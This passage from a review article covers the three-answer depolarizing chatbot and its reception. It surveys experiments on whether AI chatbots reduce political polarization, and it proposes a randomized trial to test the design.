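Companies are now trying to supply the kind of partisan chatbots Rozado predicted, with mixed success. Brookings tested two from conservative social media companies, Gab's Arya and Truth Social's Truth Search. Arya scored at the far-right end of the Pew Research Center's political typology, though it often changed its answers when Brookings repeated a question. Truth Search cited a few mostly conservative outlets but still scored as left-leaning on both quizzes Brookings used. The tests do not show whether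 people are sorting themselves by politics, as Rozado feared.

### Reception

The finished chatbot attracted much less attention than the first RightWingGPT, which major newspapers and magazines covered. McIntosh discussed it in a friendly bonus episode of the podcast Outrage Overload. The episode's notes, *Depolarizing AI and the Evolution of Political Discourse*, describe the conversation as one that "offers hope". Gurteen's short recommendation in 2025 was also warm. Neither examined the quality of the chatbot's answers.

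Rozado's 2024 paper has had more influence, mainly as evidence that chatbots lean left and that developers can cheaply steer them. Mowshowitz used it to discuss how fine-tuning shapes a chatbot's politics, and Brookings copied the wording of Rozado's quiz prompts to compare its results with his. Both were more interested in his measurements and methods than in the idea of a depolarizing answer.

### Where the positions part

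The case for three answers is strongest if no single answer can seem fair to both sides. If developers could write one that most conservatives and most progressives accepted, it would be better than three labeled answers. Rozado assumes in his recommendations that developers can come reasonably close to writing such an answer, while the op-ed treats bias as permanent.

Another disagreement is about whether fine-tuning can change a model's values without making its factual answers less accurate. Someone could test this by asking LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT the same factual questions and checking the replies. The main question about the depolarizing answer is whether committed partisans recognize their own values in it. McIntosh expects that they can, but his critic on abortion thought they never would on that issue.

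The echo-chamber dispute depends on who would choose to use such a chatbot. It could help curious people understand their opponents but do little to reduce polarization if the most hostile partisans don't use it.

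## What experiments show about chatbots and polarization

If the chatbot works as its makers hope, people who read all three answers should become less hostile to the other side, or less extreme in their own views, than similar people who do not. Rozado and McIntosh cite no trial of this in their op-ed, and apparently nobody has published one. The closest evidence comes from experiments on other chatbots, most of which held live conversations with people instead of showing them a set of written answers.

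Some of these experiments report effects as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

### Persuading people toward the middle

*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports two randomized trials with Americans who did not start at the midpoint of a seven-point opinion scale. In the first, 811 people spent up to six minutes talking with GPT-4o about US support for Ukraine. Half of them got a version instructed to persuade them toward the midpoint, which was to keep support at its current level.

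The persuasive chatbot moved people an average of 0.39 points closer to the midpoint than the control chatbot did. Walter describes this as a drop of about 20 percentage points in polarization. Most people in both groups did not change their answer, so the average reflects larger moves by a minority. The effect was still statistically significant about a month later, in a survey that Walter disguised as an unrelated study.

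The control chatbot's instructions were to validate people's opinions and leave them more confident, so part of the difference could come from it hardening their views. This was probably not the main cause, because the gap between liberals and conservatives in the control group stayed the same.

Affective polarization barely changed. People who talked with the persuasive chatbot felt no warmer toward their opponents than the control group did. They were also no more likely to think that their opponents shared their moral values, but they did report understanding them better.

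The second trial, with 838 people, was about immigration. Some people chatted with GPT-4o, some with a person who would earn a $1 bonus for changing their mind, and some just read a list of five arguments for immigration and five against. That list is fairly similar to the website's left and right answers. Polarization fell by roughly 10 percentage points, with no significant differences between the groups.

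This is encouraging for a website that shows people text, but the trial had no untreated group, so some of the shift might have happened anyway. Someone who starts at the end of a scale and answers a little carelessly the second time can only move toward the middle.

People who read the list also reported understanding their opponents less well than before, while the chatbot slightly increased the belief that opponents shared their moral values. People in all three groups gave similar amounts, between 20 and 25 cents of a dollar, to someone with the opposite opinion. Reading both sides' arguments may therefore bring positions closer without improving how people see each other.

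Walter also found that people tended to move less toward the midpoint when GPT-4o used more arguments in a conversation. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to doubt that three answers will always work better than two.

### The chatbot's manner

Hruschka and Appel, in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether a chatbot's manner matters. Across two experiments, 1,035 people talked with GPT-4o-mini. Most discussed the political issue on which they held their most extreme view, such as gun regulation or the budget deficit, and the chatbot argued against them. One version of the chatbot was blunt. Another used receptive wording, hedging its claims and acknowledging the other person's view. A third used both receptive wording and active listening, which mainly meant asking questions. A control group chatted about firefighters.

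Issue polarization fell by about the same amount relative to the control group whether the chatbot was blunt (*d* = 0.28) or was receptive and listened (*d* = 0.27).

The listening chatbot had more effect on feelings. It left people warmer toward those who disagreed with them than the control chat did (*d* = 0.23), and much warmer than the blunt chatbot did (*d* = 0.55). A version that used receptive wording without the listening did better than the blunt chatbot but not the control chat. Only about 125 people tried that version, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Hruschka and Appel measured everything immediately after the conversation, so they could not tell how long the effects lasted.

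The three-answer chatbot can copy the receptive wording, and courteous answers are probably better than blunt ones. It mainly answers people's questions instead of asking about their opinions, but it is unclear how much that matters. Hruschka and Appel compared receptive versions with and without listening in only one experiment. They found no difference between their effects, so they dropped the version without listening from the second experiment.

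Other evidence suggests that a chatbot can help by making users reason for themselves. In one of two experiments in *Beyond argumentation*, which had 5,000 participants in total, an AI system asked people to spell out the arguments for their own positions. This moderated extreme views on a gun policy more than reflective writing did. The three-answer chatbot does the reasoning for its users, so it probably does not have this benefit.

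### Disagreement, agreement and labels

In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (2026), Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues had 469 Americans debate or discuss a political issue with a chatbot. Some defended their own opinion while the chatbot argued the other side. Others had to argue against their own opinion while the chatbot defended it.

Zhu and colleagues expected playing devil's advocate to work better, as it had in classrooms, but both affective polarization (*d* = 0.21) and issue polarization (*d* = 0.20) fell more among people who defended their own opinion while the chatbot argued against it. The researchers suggest that people who played devil's advocate were less willing to reconsider because a knowledgeable chatbot was making the case for what they already believed.

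If so, the three-answer format has a built-in weakness, because one answer will usually support the reader's existing view. A conservative might read the right-wing answer, feel confirmed, and take less from the other two. The opposing answer may still help, but the experiment suggests the benefit would be brief. When participants came back two weeks later to discuss a new topic, the improvement in their feelings had gone.

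It may also matter who is disagreeing. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), Kim, Seckin and colleagues had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans talk with a chatbot that represented either their own party or the other one and either agreed or disagreed with them. They measured affective polarization as warmth toward one's own party minus warmth toward the other, each rated from 0 to 100.

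| Chatbot's party and stance | Change in affective polarization, compared with an own-party chatbot that agreed |
|---|---|
| Other party, agreed | −5.3 points |
| Own party, disagreed | −3.1 points |
| Other party, disagreed | −3.0 points, but not robust |

A chatbot opponent that agreed with people made them warmer toward the other party. A chatbot ally that disagreed mostly made them cooler toward their own party, which narrowed the gap between their feelings toward the two parties without making them like their opponents more. The result for an opponent that disagreed disappeared when the researchers counted only people who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance. People's policy positions did not change, and nearly all the effects were gone after a month.

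The website's labels mostly recreate the least promising of these situations, because a progressive who opens the right-wing answer expects disagreement and usually gets it. The makers could make the answers more surprising by having each partisan model point out where many people on its side agree with the other side. Kim and colleagues note that an opponent could also surprise people by being unusually warm or reasonable, but they did not test this. That is close to what the makers meant by "responsible" views. The depolarizing answer doesn't represent any party, so Kim and colleagues' results offer little guidance on it.

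Labels can also make an answer less convincing. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that ChatGPT was less persuasive to people who had been led to see it as biased against their own party. The effect did not differ significantly among strong partisans or people who especially distrusted the other party. The makers of the three-answer chatbot might welcome this effect, since they wanted readers to allow for bias. But a reader who discounts the other side's answer because of its label is also less likely to learn from it.

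### Ordinary and one-sided chatbots

Ordinary chatbots do not seem to reduce polarization just by discussing politics. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) recruited 4,088 Americans and had most of them discuss policy proposals with one of six assistants, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans across 65 proposals changed by +0.03 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which was not statistically significant.

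The gap had fallen by 0.31 points in earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals, in which people read balanced briefings, talked in small groups and questioned experts. The researchers did not plan the party-gap analysis in advance, and it concerns policy positions, not feelings. Still, the result gives the makers a reason to try a special design. Their website resembles the briefings but not the conversations with other people, and the polls cannot show which of these narrowed the gap.

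Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) found in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* that one-sided chatbots can influence people considerably. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo, the model Rozado had fine-tuned, hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. Then 299 Democrats and Republicans each used one version to learn about obscure political topics and to divide a city's budget.

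Members of both parties moved toward the chatbot's side, even when it opposed their own. Democrats who consulted the conservative version cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal version raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. People whose chatbot shared their politics also shifted their budgets, compared with people who used the neutral version.

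That last result supports part of Rozado's echo-chamber warning, because it suggests that a like-minded chatbot can push people further in the direction they already lean. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the result is not evidence that people would choose such a chatbot. The website discloses the slant of its answers, unlike the chatbots in this experiment, but disclosure may not be enough to prevent influence, since people who noticed the bias were influenced about as much as those who did not. However, a label tells people about the slant in advance, and the experiment on perceived bias suggests that a warning can help.

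People may resist more on familiar issues. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 people discuss US defense spending with chatbots that used the same facts but appealed to different values. The chatbots shifted average preferences in the intended directions. But a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favored cuts, and more than half of liberals resisted the one that favored increases. Those who resisted became more committed to their original positions.

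The study was exploratory and covered a single issue. If the pattern holds more widely, the opposing answer could harden some readers' views, and McIntosh would have good reason to want the depolarizing answer to appeal to values each side already holds.

### Whether people read the other side

A chatbot called Infobot comes closer to the website's format. *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust of conspiracy believers* (Dolan, 2026) describes two studies, with 177 and 58 people, in which Infobot offered eight headlines about climate change. Four reflected mainstream science and four took opposing views, including that climate change is a hoax. People chose which summaries to read.

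Strong believers in conspiracy theories trusted Infobot more than other people did, so a format that includes opposing views can appeal to people who distrust mainstream media. In the larger study, these believers opened about as many mainstream summaries as other participants did, but spent significantly less time on them than on the alternative ones. A trial of the three-answer chatbot would therefore have to record what people read. The studies measured trust and reading habits, not polarization.

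### A trial of the three answers

Researchers could test the makers' claim by randomly assigning people to five groups. Each person in four of the groups would ask about several political issues, and the control group would ask about other subjects.

| Group | What people would see |
|---|---|
| Control | Answers about a nonpolitical topic |
| Neutral answer | One answer from an ordinary assistant |
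| Two answers | Labeled left and right answers |
| Three answers | The same two answers plus the depolarizing answer |
| Static text | A fixed list of arguments from both sides, written by people |

Comparing three answers with two would show what the depolarizing answer adds. Comparing two answers with the neutral one would show whether two partisan answers work better than one balanced summary. A group given the static text would show whether the website does anything a printed page could not. The same language model should write all the chatbot answers, and the total length should be similar in each group, so that better writing or extra reading does not explain the result.

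The trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 15.7/*d*² people per group. For an effect of 0.2, that is about 390 people per group, or nearly 2,000 in all. Two versions of the same website might differ by only 0.1, which would require almost 8,000 people in all.

For issue polarization, the researchers should measure both the distance from the midpoint and the gap between the parties. For affective polarization, they should report warmth toward each party separately, because the difference can shrink when people cool toward their own party without warming to the other. They could also ask people to explain an opponent's position and have opponents judge whether the explanation is fair. That would test understanding more directly than self-ratings, and it would suit the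 makers' aim of going beyond moderation. A disguised follow-up a month later would show whether any effect lasts.

The answers should appear in random order, each hidden until the reader opens it, and the software should record which ones people open and for how long. The main analysis should still compare the full groups, regardless of which answers people opened, because those who choose to read the other side's answer may be less hostile to begin with.

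Afterward, the researchers could offer everyone a month's free use of either the three-answer chatbot or one that matches their politics. Their choices would show whether hostile partisans want to hear from the other side when they aren't paid to.
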